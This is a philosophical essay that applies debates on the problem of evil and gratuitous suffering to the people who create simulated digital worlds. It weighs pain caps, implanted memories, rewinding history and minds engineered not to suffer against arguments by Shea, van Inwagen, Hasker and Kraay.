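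The creators of a digital world can't use its physics to excuse the suffering its frosts cause, because they wrote that physics. A surgeon, by contrast, can blame human biology for the pain of an operation because the surgeon didn't design the human body. The creators would instead have to show that every gentler set of laws would have lost the good, or that gentler laws were beyond their skill or their computers. They have a somewhat better excuse once the world is running, since people may have built their lives around its climate and a sudden change could do more harm than the frost, but this doesn't cover frosts they could have foreseen at the start.

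Being unable to prevent suffering is a real excuse, but it is often a reason to wait rather than go ahead. A doctor who has no anaesthetic may have to operate if the patient would otherwise die. A mind that doesn't exist yet is in no danger, so creators who can't yet make one without exposing it to agony can wait until somebody learns how.

Lack of money is a weaker excuse for allowing suffering than it looks, because creators also choose how many people to create. Suppose a community's computers could run either a billion inhabitants with no protection against disease or 800 million with software that prevents serious illness. The community could protect everyone it creates by creating fewer people. HedWeb's *Objections*, which defends the philosopher David Pearce's case for abolishing suffering, points out that every simulated world uses computing power that could have run a different one.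 It asks why anybody would use that power for a mediocre or miserable world instead of the best worlds they could build. Some people would answer that 200 million extra lives are worth the additional illness, but the community would have to defend that as a claim about value.

### Shea's argument

In *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds* (2017), the philosopher Brendan Shea applies the problem of evil to people who make digital worlds. Shea starts from Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users the experiences they found most pleasant. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. One reason is that users couldn't show courage or compassion in the machine, because they would face no danger and meet nobody who was really suffering.

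Shea's remedy is to fill the machine with conscious, human-like minds whom the user could really help or harm. This might make life inside it meaningful, but it also gives the user a reason to want companions with problems. Shea sets out the difficulty in four steps:

1. Any virtual world that its user would find worth creating will contain significant evil, such as suffering or frustrated desires.
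2. It is wrong to create a world with significant evil if one has the power and knowledge to create one with less.
3. The user has that power and knowledge.
4. So it is wrong to create any virtual world that its user would find worth creating.

The plausibility of the first premise depends on what the user wants. Shea thinks significant suffering follows almost inevitably from the wish to make a difference to others, but people can make a difference without relieving misery. Shea's own example of a pleasant world is a coffee shop where the user talks philosophy with minds modelled on great philosophers. The user could change their opinions, teach them the violin or become their closest friend. The minds would sometimes be lonely or lose an argument, but that is hardly significant evil. The premise is more plausible for users who want to be rescuers.

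The second premise compares worlds only by how much evil they contain. An empty world contains none, so the premise would forbid every world with significant evil, however much good it held. We can repair it by saying that creating the worse world is wrong if the creator could have achieved the same good, or nearly the same, with less evil. This turns the premise into the necessity test and changes the conclusion. Suppose three worlds, with 50, 20 and 8 units of suffering, would serve the user's purpose equally well. The first two fail the test, but the third passes if nobody can build a gentler one that serves the purpose as well, and if the purpose is good enough to justify 8 units. The repaired argument therefore forbids needlessly harsh worlds but may allow others that a user would find worthwhile.

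Shea defends the third premise with a modest claim. Human creators can't predict how each life will go, but they can predict that people will fare worse on average in a zombie apocalypse than in a rich world devoted to art and science. The premise is secure when worlds differ this much, but much less so when they are similar. Someone choosing from a menu of five worlds may have no mild option, and then the menu's designers deserve some of the blame.

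### What freedom and regular laws excuse

Shea then asks whether the usual theodicies could excuse the creators. Shea sets aside the undetermined freedom on which the free-will theodicy usually relies, because creators would have no obvious way to grant or withhold it. They could give inhabitants autonomy, the ability to govern their own actions, but it is logically possible for autonomous people never to hurt one another, so the creators can't defend harm as an unavoidable result of autonomy.

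Human creators have an excuse that God lacks. Critics of the free-will theodicy say that God could have picked a world in which everyone freely does right. People who build digital worlds couldn't find such a world, because they would have to predict every choice in each possible world they considered. Shea also doubts that they could write a program to block each harmful choice in advance. The program would have to determine how well each inhabitant was doing from the computer's memory, and its constant interventions would leave the user with nothing important to decide.

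Shea concludes that an acceptable world must let its inhabitants frustrate one another's desires to some extent. A law of nature that forced them to obey the user's spoken orders would be highly immoral. But that freedom doesn't excuse a world built for combat. Although the soldiers may be guilty of their crimes, the creators are still to blame for giving them violent tempers or a political system that leads to war.

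Shea's doubts about a protective program are convincing only if the program has to prevent every harm. Detecting that someone is holding a child under water is much easier than predicting a cruel remark, and stopping the drowning doesn't interfere with nearly all of the inhabitants' other choices.

On natural evils, Shea largely agrees with Richard Swinburne's argument that people need simple, uniform laws of nature to learn how their world works and make decisions that matter. Shea adds that users who kept reshaping the world would ruin the inhabitants' long-term projects. Computers add another constraint, since a finite machine has to be able to calculate each state of the world from the one before.

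God might secretly suspend a law wherever nobody would notice. Shea thinks human creators couldn't do this reliably, because they would have to anticipate what the world's future scientists might discover from the evidence left behind. But creators could make a world gentler without secret exceptions, by making it a law that pain never rises above a certain level. The inhabitants could discover this law and rely on it as they rely on gravity. Unlike the laws of Hick's painless paradise, this one would always hold. The world would still be regular, because regularity means that the same causes have the same effects, however mild those effects are.

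#### Why Shea rejects the soul-making defence

Shea says that creators can't defend natural evils as opportunities for soul-making, because designing worlds that make souls is "clearly beyond the scope of limited human creators". Hick's whole scheme, which ends with everyone perfected after death, is beyond them. Shea also denies that creators could compensate victims with a digital afterlife. Endless pleasure would put victims in something like Nozick's original experience machine, which they would probably find unsatisfying. A meaningful new world for each victim would need more inhabitants, some of whom would suffer and need worlds of their own, and so on without end. The victims could perhaps avoid this regress by sharing one world and helping one another.

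However, the remark isn't enough to reject soul-making altogether. Parents and teachers are limited too, and they sometimes help people become braver and kinder. The case Shea discusses offers a better reason. Its creators build the world to give a user something meaningful to do, so they can't honestly say they included a plague for the inhabitants' benefit. A community that did aim at the inhabitants' growth could at least offer that defence, though the mixed evidence from human beings would make it hard to prove.

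#### Necessary conditions that are not enough

Shea argues that theodicies help identify what any acceptable world must include, but not what would be enough to make a world acceptable. The inhabitants must have a chance to live autonomous lives and be able to discover their world's laws and what kind of world it is. Users might prefer to hide their role, for privacy or because they want the inhabitants to treat them as equals. Shea compares this to parents deceiving their adult children about their genetic history. Creators can take account of what each mind can understand and bear, but they must leave it some way to reach the truth.

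A world could meet all these conditions and still be wrong to create. Its people might be free and well informed, and live under orderly laws, yet die of a plague that the creators could have left out. The value of freedom and order explains the world's choices and laws, but not the plague. Shea therefore thinks theodicies can justify only a minimal amount of evil in worlds made for their users. Shea allows that more might be permissible in a world made for something morally weightier, such as research that benefits others.

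Some of the conditions also seem too strong for simpler minds. For example, a digital dog could have a good life without learning that it lived in a computer.

### A milder world

The simplest way to reduce suffering is to keep the laws of nature and change the starting conditions. Shea suggests that creators could leave out some pathogens and predators and limit how fast animals reproduce. Limiting reproduction matters because prey without predators may multiply until they starve. These changes could prevent an enormous amount of suffering without miracles. People would still have accidents, lose elections and need to learn skills such as building bridges.

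Some goods would disappear along with the diseases. Nobody could discover a cure for smallpox in a world without smallpox, but doctors could still learn to set bones, and scientists would have the rest of nature to investigate. If the creators want wolves and deer for the sake of a wild landscape, they could make animals that behave normally but feel nothing, as Facal suggests for the inhabitants of research worlds. This would prevent the animals' pain, but it would prevent any enjoyment too.

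### Less pain in the same world

Pain warns people about injury, so creators who removed it entirely might leave the inhabitants unable to look after themselves. Capping pain would keep most of the warning, but if pain normally runs from 0 to 10 and the cap is 5, a burn and a crushed leg might feel equally bad. Creators could instead halve every value. A scratch would drop from 2 to 1 and a burn from 8 to 4, so the burn would still feel more urgent. The inhabitants might respond to a 4 as quickly as humans respond to an 8, depending on how the creators designed their motivation.

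A cap on suffering might even protect the goods that hardship is supposed to produce. Someone in extreme pain can hardly think about anything else, let alone make a brave or generous decision. Pain may help form people's character if it leaves them able to choose, but pain that takes away control of their thoughts is much harder to defend on those grounds.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, speculate about a more drastic approach, in which a benevolent AI would re-create a painful period of history but switch off people's experience whenever their pain passed a certain threshold. Those people would then be philosophical zombies, behaving as before but feeling nothing, and would afterwards have false memories of the agony.

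Switching off a person's experience while their body carries on would spare them the worst of the pain, but it could also remove part of the good. Suppose a man trapped in a burning house uses his last strength to push his daughter out of the window. If the creators had already switched off his experience, his body would still have saved her, but he would not have experienced choosing to do it. They could avoid this problem by waiting until he had no choices left to make. Rowe's fawn had none left once it was burned, so it would lose nothing of value if its experience ended then. The proposal also assumes that a body can go on behaving normally without experience, which may be false if consciousness helps to control behaviour.

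### Memories of a hardship that never happened

Creators might skip the hardship and implant memories of it. Facal discusses Bostrom's suggestion that simulators could have planted our memories of past suffering that never took place. Facal objects that thinking about painful memories can bring back painful feelings, so some of the suffering would be real and present. Facal also finds it hard to see why simulators would give anyone such memories.

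A creator who wanted to produce wise or resilient people could answer the second objection. The first still applies, and a memory of torture could make someone miserable for years. Creators would have to show that the improvement in people's characters outweighed the suffering the memories caused, and they might do better to implant memories of a difficult apprenticeship instead.

Turchin and colleagues notice another problem with false memories. To make a coherent memory of a famine, the creators might have to simulate the famine, and then somebody might suffer in it after all. But they could reuse the memory. If one person suffered 100 units in a hardship and the creators copied the memory into a million others, the total suffering would be 100 units instead of 100 million, though that person would still have suffered for everyone else's sake.

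The million people would also be badly mistaken about their own lives. Shea's condition doesn't completely rule out implanted memories, because creators could tell people which memories were false. But a person who learned the truth might no longer feel that the struggle was theirs.

### Taking the hardship back

Creators with enough control might let something terrible happen and then undo it. In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) asks why morally advanced creators might have made a world like ours.

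In one case, the creators can't fully predict or control their world. They might be blameless if it was the first in which minds that matter morally had appeared, and they might see shutting it down as a kind of genocide. After seeing the results, they would need a very good reason to make another. Gualeni also imagines that they compute the world's whole history at once, as a timeless object. They couldn't examine it until every experience was already part of it, and editing it would only produce a second world and wouldn't change the suffering in the first.

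In the other case, the creators have complete control, like Bostrom's simulators. They could rewind the world to before life began, or edit it so that its inhabitants "unexperience" what happened to them. Gualeni concludes that benevolent creators with this power would have cleaned up a world like ours, unless they had forgotten that it was running.

But rewinding cannot undo suffering that has already happened. If a woman burns to death on Monday and the creators rewind the world to Sunday, they can spare her family the grief and give her back the rest of her life, but she still suffered in the fire.

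An omnipotent God might be able to preserve people's free choice without leaving any evil in history. Lebens and Goldschmidt (2017), in *The Promise of a New Past*, draw on two nineteenth-century rabbis to develop a theory that God can change the past. One version uses a second dimension of time, called hypertime, over which history can change. They compare God to a film director who lets people play their lives freely, cuts the scenes that went badly and asks for another take. Eventually the people freely produce a good history with no evil in it.

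Creators of a digital world can rerun a scene, but they can't change the past of their own world, where the earlier runs took place. If a scene causes 10 units of suffering in each of four runs and none in the fifth, a recording of the fifth run will show no suffering, even though people have felt 40 units of it.

In *Can God Promise Us a New Past?*, Faul (2020) objects to the theory even in God's case. Faul argues that if God can erase an evil and keep all the good that followed, the good never needed the evil, and God could have begun with the corrected history. Goldschmidt and Lebens (2020) reply in *Hyper-Past Evils* that their theory lets God give people free will while ensuring that they will never have misused it. The earlier versions of history would then have a purpose, because people, not God, would have to find their way to the good version.

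A digital creator could use this reply to defend letting two families make several attempts to settle a feud. It wouldn't justify a plague, since nobody in the world chose it. Lebens and Goldschmidt admit they can't easily explain why God would allow natural evils even in the early takes.

### Minds that don't suffer

Designers could also change the inhabitants instead of the world. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) ask how engineers could keep the practical benefits of consciousness without the suffering. They rely on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account, in which a mind suffers when it is in a bad state that it identifies with and can't escape. On this account, suffering requires both states that feel bad and a self-model, the mind's picture of itself as the one having them.

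Removing either would prevent suffering, but Agarwal and Edelman think a mind needs both in order to pursue its goals. They suggest three alternatives:

- Engineers could train a mind to identify with bare awareness instead of with its self-model, as some experienced meditators say they do. Bad states would still occur and guide behaviour, but the mind wouldn't regard them as happening to it.
- In many learning systems one part acts and another part, the critic, scores the results. A mind that included the critic in its picture of itself might suffer less, because it would understand where its bad feelings came from and could see itself making progress.
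- Engineers could switch the self-model off during routine work and use simple monitoring programs to switch it on when the mind needed it.

The last proposal, from Agarwal and Edelman, would spare a mind the most suffering if its life were uneventful. The self-model would return for difficult choices, especially when the mind's survival was at stake, so the mind could suffer at the same moments when Turchin and colleagues would switch off its experience. If courage matters, Agarwal and Edelman's timing is better for preserving it, but it would reduce pain less than Turchin and colleagues' timing.

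Agarwal and Edelman also report evidence against eliminating bad feelings. In simulations of evolution that Edelman ran with a colleague, good feelings alone motivated agents less effectively than a mixture of good feelings after success and bad ones after failure. Metzinger goes further and claims that a mind needs suffering to motivate itself and become truly intelligent. Agarwal and Edelman leave the question open. If Metzinger is wrong but the simulations are right, the only drawback of happier minds might be that they learn more slowly, which a community that protects its inhabitants from competition could accept.

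Pearce wants to replace suffering with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", according to EA Forum's *David Pearce*. The people he imagines would always feel good, but how good would depend on what was happening. If human feelings run from −10 to +10, creators could add 15 to every value, making the range +5 to +25. Touching a hot stove might lower a person's feelings by 12 points on either scale. Pearce's people would pull their hands away as fast as anyone else if only the size of the drop matters, but they would be slower if a mind has to feel bad in absolute terms before it acts urgently.

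Nobody has built such a mind, so creators can't yet count on this route. The psychologist Bastian (2018), in *The Other Side of Happiness*, criticises Pearce's project and complains that people rarely consider what getting rid of pain would mean. People without pain could still have something to lose. A person whose worst day is a +5 could still make a great sacrifice by giving up a life at +20 to save a friend.

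### What courage requires

Suppose Ines, who lives in a digital world, rows across a flooded river at night to reach a family stranded on a roof. Her courage might involve real danger, her belief that there is danger, her fear, and any injury she suffers, but these don't all contribute equally to it.

Whether she is brave depends mostly on what she believes. If she did not know the river was in flood, she was lucky rather than brave. But if she set out wrongly thinking the boat was about to sink, she was as brave as she would have been if it really were. The creators could therefore give her a chance to be brave by making a harmless river look deadly.

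Fear gives the rescuer something to overcome. Some people would say that she needs only to understand and accept the risk, and that a calm rescuer can be as brave as a trembling one. Even if courage does require fear, it doesn't require terror, which might stop her from rowing. A creator who kept fear low enough for people to think clearly would probably get more courage than one who allowed terror.

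An injury adds nothing to the courage of setting out. A rower who crushes her hand against a floating tree was just as brave when she left the bank as she would have been if the tree had missed her. If she keeps rowing, she also shows fortitude, which does require something unpleasant to endure. But she could show fortitude by enduring exhaustion and cold water, without the broken bones.

Real danger is harder to replace. Creators could secretly make sure that no rower ever drowned, but after a few thousand safe crossings people would notice, and rowing across would no longer take courage. To prevent this, the creators would have to stage accidents or falsify memories for as long as the world lasted, which would violate Shea's rule against large-scale deception. If they want people to show courage without being deceived, they need some real risk. With 100,000 crossings a year and a 1 in 500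 chance of an accident, they should expect about 200 accidents a year, even though no particular act of courage requires one.

The creators can still decide what happens in an accident. A rower who goes under might feel no pain and wake up on the bank with no memory of the past year. That would be a serious loss, and people would have good reason to fear it. The stranded family could face the same loss, so rescuing them would matter. There would still be 200 accidents, but nobody would die in agony, and Ines would still need courage to push off.

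### A real history of struggle

Someone who values hard-won virtue could accept all this and still insist that nothing can replace having really done it. A second woman might have the same character as Ines and an implanted memory of the same night. No test of courage could tell them apart, but the family is alive because of Ines and owes her its gratitude. Ines can be proud of what she did, while the other woman is mistaken about her own life. Many people find this link to real actions missing from Nozick's machine, and it supports Hick's view that how someone became good can matter as well as how good they are.

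Lebens and Goldschmidt consider a case that strengthens this argument. A nurse cares for a patient with a disease, and God later deletes the disease from history. The nurse will then have been caring for a healthy person, or for nobody. Deleting the disease also deletes the nurse's kindness, because the kindness was a response to it. Some of the best things people do for one another are responses to trouble, and no creator can keep them while removing all the trouble they respond to.

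This is a good argument against implanted memories, staged disasters and attempts to erase what happened. It is much weaker against routes that leave people's histories true, because a struggle can be real without being terrible. Ines still crosses a real river if drowning is painless, if the creators have halved her pain, or if the town has never had cholera. A nurse's kindness in sitting up all night with a patient is just as real if the patient is weak and frightened but not in agony.

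Nobody can show the kindness of staying with someone in agony unless someone is in agony. A defender of harsher worlds might reply that this is a deeper kindness, but the creators would then have to argue that the extra depth is worth the extra agony, even though the patient would bear it. The nurse is unlikely to agree, because a nurse who had morphine would give it to the patient at once, even if that meant losing the chance to show the deeper kindness.

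## Two objections to banning all gratuitous suffering

Most philosophers think a good God would prevent gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that nobody needs. Peter van Inwagen and William Hasker, two Christian philosophers, deny that God would prevent all of it. Van Inwagen thinks there may be no least amount of suffering that serves God's purposes, so God has to allow more than he needs. If so, creators of digital worlds may also be unable to obey a ban on all gratuitous suffering. Hasker thinks people would lose much of their reason to behave well if they knew God prevented all needless suffering. On his view, creators could obey the ban, but the inhabitants might become worse people.

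### One horror fewer

Van Inwagen tells a story that he thinks may be true for all anyone knows. In it, human beings turned away from God, who wants to bring them back. He needs their cooperation to do this, so they must learn what it means to live apart from him, which is to live in a world where innocent children die horribly for no reason. If God prevented every horror, he would hide from them what living apart from him means.

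*Vagueness and the Problem of Evil* (Oliveira 2021) quotes van Inwagen's central claim that if God's plan can succeed with at most n horrors, it can succeed equally well with at most n − 1. Van Inwagen infers that any line God draws will be arbitrary, and that God will allow some horrors he could have prevented without harming the plan. He argues similarly that God could have spared Rowe's fawn, and two or three others like it, without making the laws of nature seriously irregular, but that God could not have spared every animal.

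Human beings draw arbitrary lines too. Van Inwagen imagines a prisoner, Blodgett, who is near the end of a ten-year sentence for assault and asks an official to release him a day early. Suppose prison's only benefit is deterring crime. Another day in prison is bad for Blodgett, and a sentence of 9 years and 364 days deters people as well as one of ten years. An official who must prevent every evil that serves no greater good should therefore release him.

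The same reasoning applies to each earlier day. If 3,650 days deter no better than 3,649, and 3,649 no better than 3,648, the official will eventually conclude that one day deters no better than none, and that Blodgett should never have gone to prison. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

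Van Inwagen blames the official's principle. He argues that nobody can have a duty to prevent every evil that serves no good, because a person who tried would never find a place to stop. The official has to choose some length of sentence, and it isn't cruel merely because a slightly shorter one would have worked. *On Evil's Vague Necessity* (Almeida, 2009) quotes his comparison with a $25 parking fine, which nobody would call unjust merely because a fine of $24.99 would deter as many drivers.

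A community that runs a famine could use this argument. If 10,000 deaths make the survivors kinder to one another, 9,999 would surely do so too, but the community had to choose some number. It could then say that no particular death shows it did anything wrong.

### The smallest pain anyone can feel

The philosopher Jeff Jordan replied that suffering can't be reduced forever. At some point a pain becomes so slight or so short that the sufferer can't tell it from a lesser one, so there must be a least amount of suffering that will do. Kraay (2014), in *Peter van Inwagen on Gratuitous Evil*, adds that this limit presumably varies between individuals, and for the same individual at different times.

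Cullison, in *A defence of the no-minimum response to the problem of evil*, defends van Inwagen on the ground that God decides how sensitive creatures are. Kraay imagines God seeing that he could achieve his purposes with less suffering if people could feel finer differences, and so considering whether to sharpen their senses. But however much he sharpened them, he could always sharpen them more, so he may reasonably leave them alone. Jordan (2011), in *Is the no-minimum claim true?*, answers that human sensitivity does have a limit, even if that limit could have been different. Kraay thinks this misses the point, because Cullison denies that God has to accept any limit.

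This dispute is about how finely God could divide pain, but van Inwagen's claim about n horrors concerns whole numbers. If 1,000 horrors are enough for God's plan and zero are not, there must be a smallest number that is enough, unless "enough" has no sharp boundary. Michael Schrynemakers thinks vagueness was van Inwagen's real point. Van Inwagen says that if God needed an impressively tall prophet, there would be no exact height the prophet had to reach. Similarly, there may be no sharp cut-off between amounts of suffering that are definitely enough and amounts that definitely aren't.

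Jordan replies that God should still prefer less suffering. If it is unclear whether either of two amounts is enough, God has a reason to choose the smaller. Kraay doubts that God would choose an unclear amount. If God's purposes required a hairy prophet, he would give the prophet so much hair that nobody could dispute that the prophet was hairy. Kraay therefore thinks the question is whether there is a least amount that is definitely enough, which vagueness doesn't settle.

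In van Inwagen's no-minimum argument, God accepts a result that is good enough, even though he could have improved it. Philosophers call this satisficing. Chris Dragos suggested that the best way to attack the argument was to ask whether God could satisfice. In *The No-Minimum argument and satisficing*, Jordan questions whether satisficing has any bearing on the argument.

### Almeida's vague minimum

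Almeida argues that van Inwagen's premises can't all be true. Van Inwagen holds that God's purposes require some evil, that the world contains more than they require, and that God could always manage with slightly less. But if God can always subtract the same small amount, he will eventually reach zero, and then his purposes require no evil. Van Inwagen used the same step-by-step reasoning against the official.

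Van Inwagen could avoid the slide by letting the subtractions shrink. Almeida measures evil in units called turps and supposes that any amount above 50 turps is enough. Starting from 60, God could halve the excess over 50 each time, going to 55, then 52.5, then 51.25, without ever reaching 50. There would then be no smallest amount that was enough, and no slide to zero. However, adding a ten-trillionth of a turp to a world with exactly 50 would turn complete failure into success. Almeida finds such a sharp border incredible, and van Inwagen denies that there is one.

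Almeida's own solution is to treat "necessary" like "tall", which can be made precise in many acceptable ways. Each way sets a different minimum amount of evil that would be enough. An evil is definitely unnecessary if it is unnecessary on every acceptable way of making the word precise, and Almeida thinks a perfect being would permit no such evil. Almeida has since argued, on other grounds, that even God could not keep gratuitous evil out of every possible world.

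An enforcer could use the idea of definitely unnecessary suffering without accepting anything about God. Suppose a community wants rationing to teach the people of a digital town to share, and reasonable ways of judging how long this takes give answers from 20 to 30 days. It is unclear whether 25 days is too long, but 200 days definitely is. The enforcer could forbid a 200-day shortage and leave the unclear cases to the community. Because the ends of the range are also blurred, the enforcer would have to choose a limit near 30 days, but the exact choice wouldn't affect the verdict on 200.

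### Stopping when the result is good enough

Kraay's main criticism of van Inwagen is about satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s to describe how people with limited knowledge make decisions. People can't list every possible result of an action, work out how good each one would be and estimate its probability. Simon suggested that they instead sort results roughly into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and choose a satisfactory one. God has no such limits, so Simon's reasons can't justify God in choosing a result that is merely satisfactory.

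Van Inwagen needs a more controversial kind of satisficing, in which someone knowingly chooses a worse option when a better one is available. John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that improves every day, and thought its owner could reasonably drink it any day it was good enough. Roy Sorensen held instead that none of the owner's options is permissible. Kraay adds that even if humans may satisfice, God is supposed to be unsurpassable, and someone who prevented one more horror would have done better than God did.

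Kraay also reports a defence of van Inwagen by Chris Tucker, who denies that van Inwagen's God is satisficing. Tucker argues that this God wants to prevent as much evil as possible and stops only because there is no best place to stop, so stopping short doesn't show a lack of concern for the victims.

The makers of digital worlds don't have to be unsurpassable, and Simon's reasons apply well to them. They can't examine every world their computers could run, so they may reasonably stop looking once they find a good one. But this doesn't entitle them to build a harsh world when they have already found a gentler one that costs no more and does as much good. Tucker's defence doesn't help them either, because a finite computer can run only a finite number of worlds. Unless some of those worlds can't be compared, at least one is no worse than any other.

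### Reasons to keep to an arbitrary line

Oliveira accepts that the phrase "necessary for deterrence" is vague but argues that the official still has reason to keep Blodgett for his last day. Even if prison does only one kind of good, the official also has to consider fairness, since earlier prisoners in Blodgett's position served their full sentences. Deterrence also depends on criminals believing that officials won't shorten sentences whenever someone asks. Refusing Blodgett's request may therefore deter crime, even though a slightly shorter sentence would have worked just as well if the court had imposed it at the start.

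Oliveira concludes that God might have a reason for allowing each particular horror, even if God's rescue plan doesn't require an exact number of horrors. God's other reasons may be impossible to check, but a rule-maker's reasons are easier to see, because people rely on a rule once it is in force and can object if it changes for others.

Suppose the creators of a digital village store the pain of a burn as a whole number from 0 to 1,000. Jordan is right about this village, because nobody's pain can fall by less than one. The creators could add finer steps, as Cullison's God could, but they would eventually run out of memory. The slide can still happen without endlessly small steps, because 800 reductions of one will take a setting of 800 to 0.

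Suppose also that the villagers suffer the following amounts of harm each year at different settings. Pain is bad in itself, but villagers who feel too little of it are slow to pull their hands out of the fire and suffer worse injuries.

| Setting for a burn | Harm from pain | Harm from injuries | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 400 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 300 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 200 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
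| 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Nobody would notice if the creators lowered the setting by one point. But between 200 and 100, each point they take off adds about 0.5 units to the total harm, and a hundred such reductions double it. The slide is persuasive because we treat each unnoticeable difference as no difference at all. Blodgett's case may be similar, since each day taken off the standard sentence might very slightly weaken its deterrent effect on crime.

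The best setting is probably close to 300. An enforcer might choose a maximum of 320 because it is safely above that, and 310 or 330 would give almost the same results. The exact number is arbitrary in that sense, but the rule is still useful because a maximum of 320 cuts the total harm to roughly half of what it was at 800.

An exact maximum also protects the villagers from gradual increases in hardship. If the enforcer allowed 321 because it is hardly worse than 320, the community could ask for 322 next, and after enough requests the setting would be back at 800. Communities that like hardship have a motive to keep asking. Oliveira's point about Blodgett gives the enforcer a good reason to refuse the first request, even though granting it would do almost no harm.

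This calculation works because safety from burns comes in degrees. So does the chance of survival in another of van Inwagen's cases, where a thousand children have a fatal disease and there is too little medicine to save them all. If the authorities divide it equally, every dose will be too small and every child will die. Van Inwagen thinks they have to choose an arbitrary number of children to save. But suppose there are 1,000 units, and that a child has a 40 per cent chance of surviving on 2 units, 90 per cent on 4 and 95 per cent on 5. Those doses would save about 200, 225 and 190 children, so 4 units is the best of the three.

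Courage and solidarity also come in degrees, although they are harder to measure. Van Inwagen's argument is more convincing for a good that people either have or lack, but whose boundary is blurred, such as understanding what it means to live without God. A community that uses this argument to defend a famine would have to say what its all-or-nothing good is, and why a much smaller famine that was not a borderline case would not have been enough.

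### Hasker's argument about morality

In a human community, people often refrain from hurting one another because they think the harm would be pointless. Hasker (1992), in *The necessity of gratuitous evil*, argues that "if God necessarily prevents gratuitous evil, morality is undermined". As Kraay sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If God prevented all gratuitous evil, people would come to know this, or at least have good reason to believe it.
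2. They would then conclude that any harm they managed to do served some good that justified it, since God would otherwise have stopped them.
3. They would have less reason to avoid harming others. They would also have less reason to fight disease and disaster, and so to develop courage, foresight and compassion.
4. God wants people to take morality seriously and to look after one another.
5. So God does not prevent all gratuitous evil.

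On this view, God has to permit needless evil, although no one has to commit any. Kraay points out that people might freely avoid every needless wrong without ever finding out that they had, and in that case they would keep their motives.

The obvious reply is that if morality depends on God's permitting these evils, they aren't gratuitous. Hasker answers with the comparison to applause, arguing that God could prevent any one of these evils without weakening morality, so each is gratuitous, but could not prevent them all without weakening it. Kraay finds this answer decisive.

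Hasker's objection matters less to an enforcer that judges whole policies. If allowing some crimes is the only way to keep people moral, and morality is worth the suffering those crimes cause, the policy of allowing them passes the necessity test. Hasker would then have shown that the test permits more than it seems to, not that it is wrong. The creators could still allow only as many serious crimes as their purpose required.

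The second step also has a gap, because a wrong can be pointless even when God has a good reason to permit it. God may permit a robbery out of respect for the thief's free will, for example, but that gives the thief no good reason to commit it. People who understood this would have as much reason as before not to rob anyone.

### Whether people would stop caring

Hasker could reply that many people wouldn't make this distinction. He says some believers already accept suffering too readily because they think everything is for the best. Kraay agrees that such people exist, but notes that others believe God prevents all gratuitous evil and still take their duties seriously. Someone who thinks murder is wrong whatever its consequences has no reason to change their mind on learning that God limits those consequences.

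Hasker at first suggested that these believers had failed to notice a conflict in their views. Kraay replies that it doesn't matter whether their views are consistent, because Hasker has predicted how people will be motivated, and these believers are counterexamples. In *God and Gratuitous Evil*, Hasker (2019) maintains that his argument survives Kraay's objections. He now says that relatively few believers are unaffected and a great many are demoralised, but Kraay objects in *Excessive Gratuitous Evil* that Hasker gives no evidence for these numbers.

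Kraay suspects that a proper experiment would be very hard to run. Creators of digital worlds could run one more easily by telling one population that serious needless suffering will be prevented, saying nothing to another, and comparing how often people in each help a stranger. The experiment wouldn't require anyone to starve, but the experimenters would still have to justify what they withheld from the second population.

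If a guarantee against gratuitous suffering does weaken people's motives, the creators could strengthen those motives. Kraay asks why God didn't do this instead of permitting gratuitous evil. Luke Gelinas suggests that people might learn courage and compassion by dealing with one another's wrongdoing, without needing natural disasters as well. Hasker thinks any world regular enough for people to make moral choices will carry some risk of natural evil. Even if he is right, a creator can keep the laws regular and still leave out earthquakes.

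### A ban on severe suffering only

A welfare floor could forbid all needless suffering in digital worlds, or only severe needless suffering. Some existing laws similarly limit how severe permitted suffering may be. The choice matters for Hasker's argument. Suppose Tomas wants to spread a cruel rumour about his sister. Under a complete ban, the creators might have to silence him whenever nothing good would come of the rumour. If they let him speak, he could tell himself that they had a good reason to allow it. Under a ban on severe suffering only, the creators have not promised to protect her from gossip, so whether she suffers depends on him.

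People could still do each other a great deal of harm under such a ban. They could lie, steal, break promises and neglect their parents, and they would have all the usual reasons not to. They could not torture anyone for long, but most people don't need that ability to take morality seriously.

The milder ban allows small needless pains, which add up to a large evil if enough people suffer them. If the creators give a billion inhabitants a pointless headache every morning, nobody suffers severely, but the total suffering is enormous. Nobody's reasons for being honest or kind depend on those headaches, so Hasker's argument doesn't justify them. A floor could therefore require creators to remove needless suffering that comes from the design of a world, even when it is mild. It could then apply the higher threshold to the harm that inhabitants do to one another, where protecting people from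 everything might leave them with little responsibility.

Hasker has extended his argument to a rule that limits total needless suffering. He imagines an official deciding whether to act against a pandemic. If she does nothing, God will have to reduce needless suffering elsewhere to keep the total within an acceptable range, and if she saves thousands of people, God can allow more elsewhere. The total stays much the same either way, so she may wonder why she should act.

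Kraay replies that very few people ever make decisions on that scale, and that most of us still help the people near us even though we know we hardly affect the total suffering in the universe. Kraay adds that the official can't rule out that her own measures will bring the total into the acceptable range, in which case nobody elsewhere has to suffer more.

Hasker's example is still a good reason not to give each digital world a quota. If a world's quota is 1,000 severe injuries a year and a doctor prevents 300 of them, the creators may allow 300 more. A limit on what may happen to each inhabitant doesn't have this effect, because curing one patient never entitles the creators to injure another.

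Hasker also thinks people sometimes fail to act until a problem becomes very bad, citing climate change. A floor that kept problems mild might therefore keep people lazy. Kraay replies with Hume's suggestion that God could have made human beings a little more industrious. Creators could do the same for their inhabitants, or make the early signs of trouble harder to ignore. Villagers might then repair a dam when they see water running through a crack, before anyone drowns.

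### Should the inhabitants know?

In a passage quoted by Kraay, Rowe (1991, *Ruminations about evil*) responds to Hasker. Rowe suggests that if people would behave badly on learning that God prevents all gratuitous evil, God should keep the policy secret, since our ignorance would be better than a world full of horrors. Hasker thinks this would require a "pervasive policy of deception", unworthy of a God who wants people to know what he is like.

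Kraay isn't sure the secrecy would be wrong if it prevented so much suffering. Rowe adds that many believers already expect God to wait until the next life before showing them clearly what he is like. But Kraay points out that anyone who says God would hide the policy from us can no longer claim to know that God has it. Rowe's original argument against God depends on that claim, so the suggestion weakens his argument.

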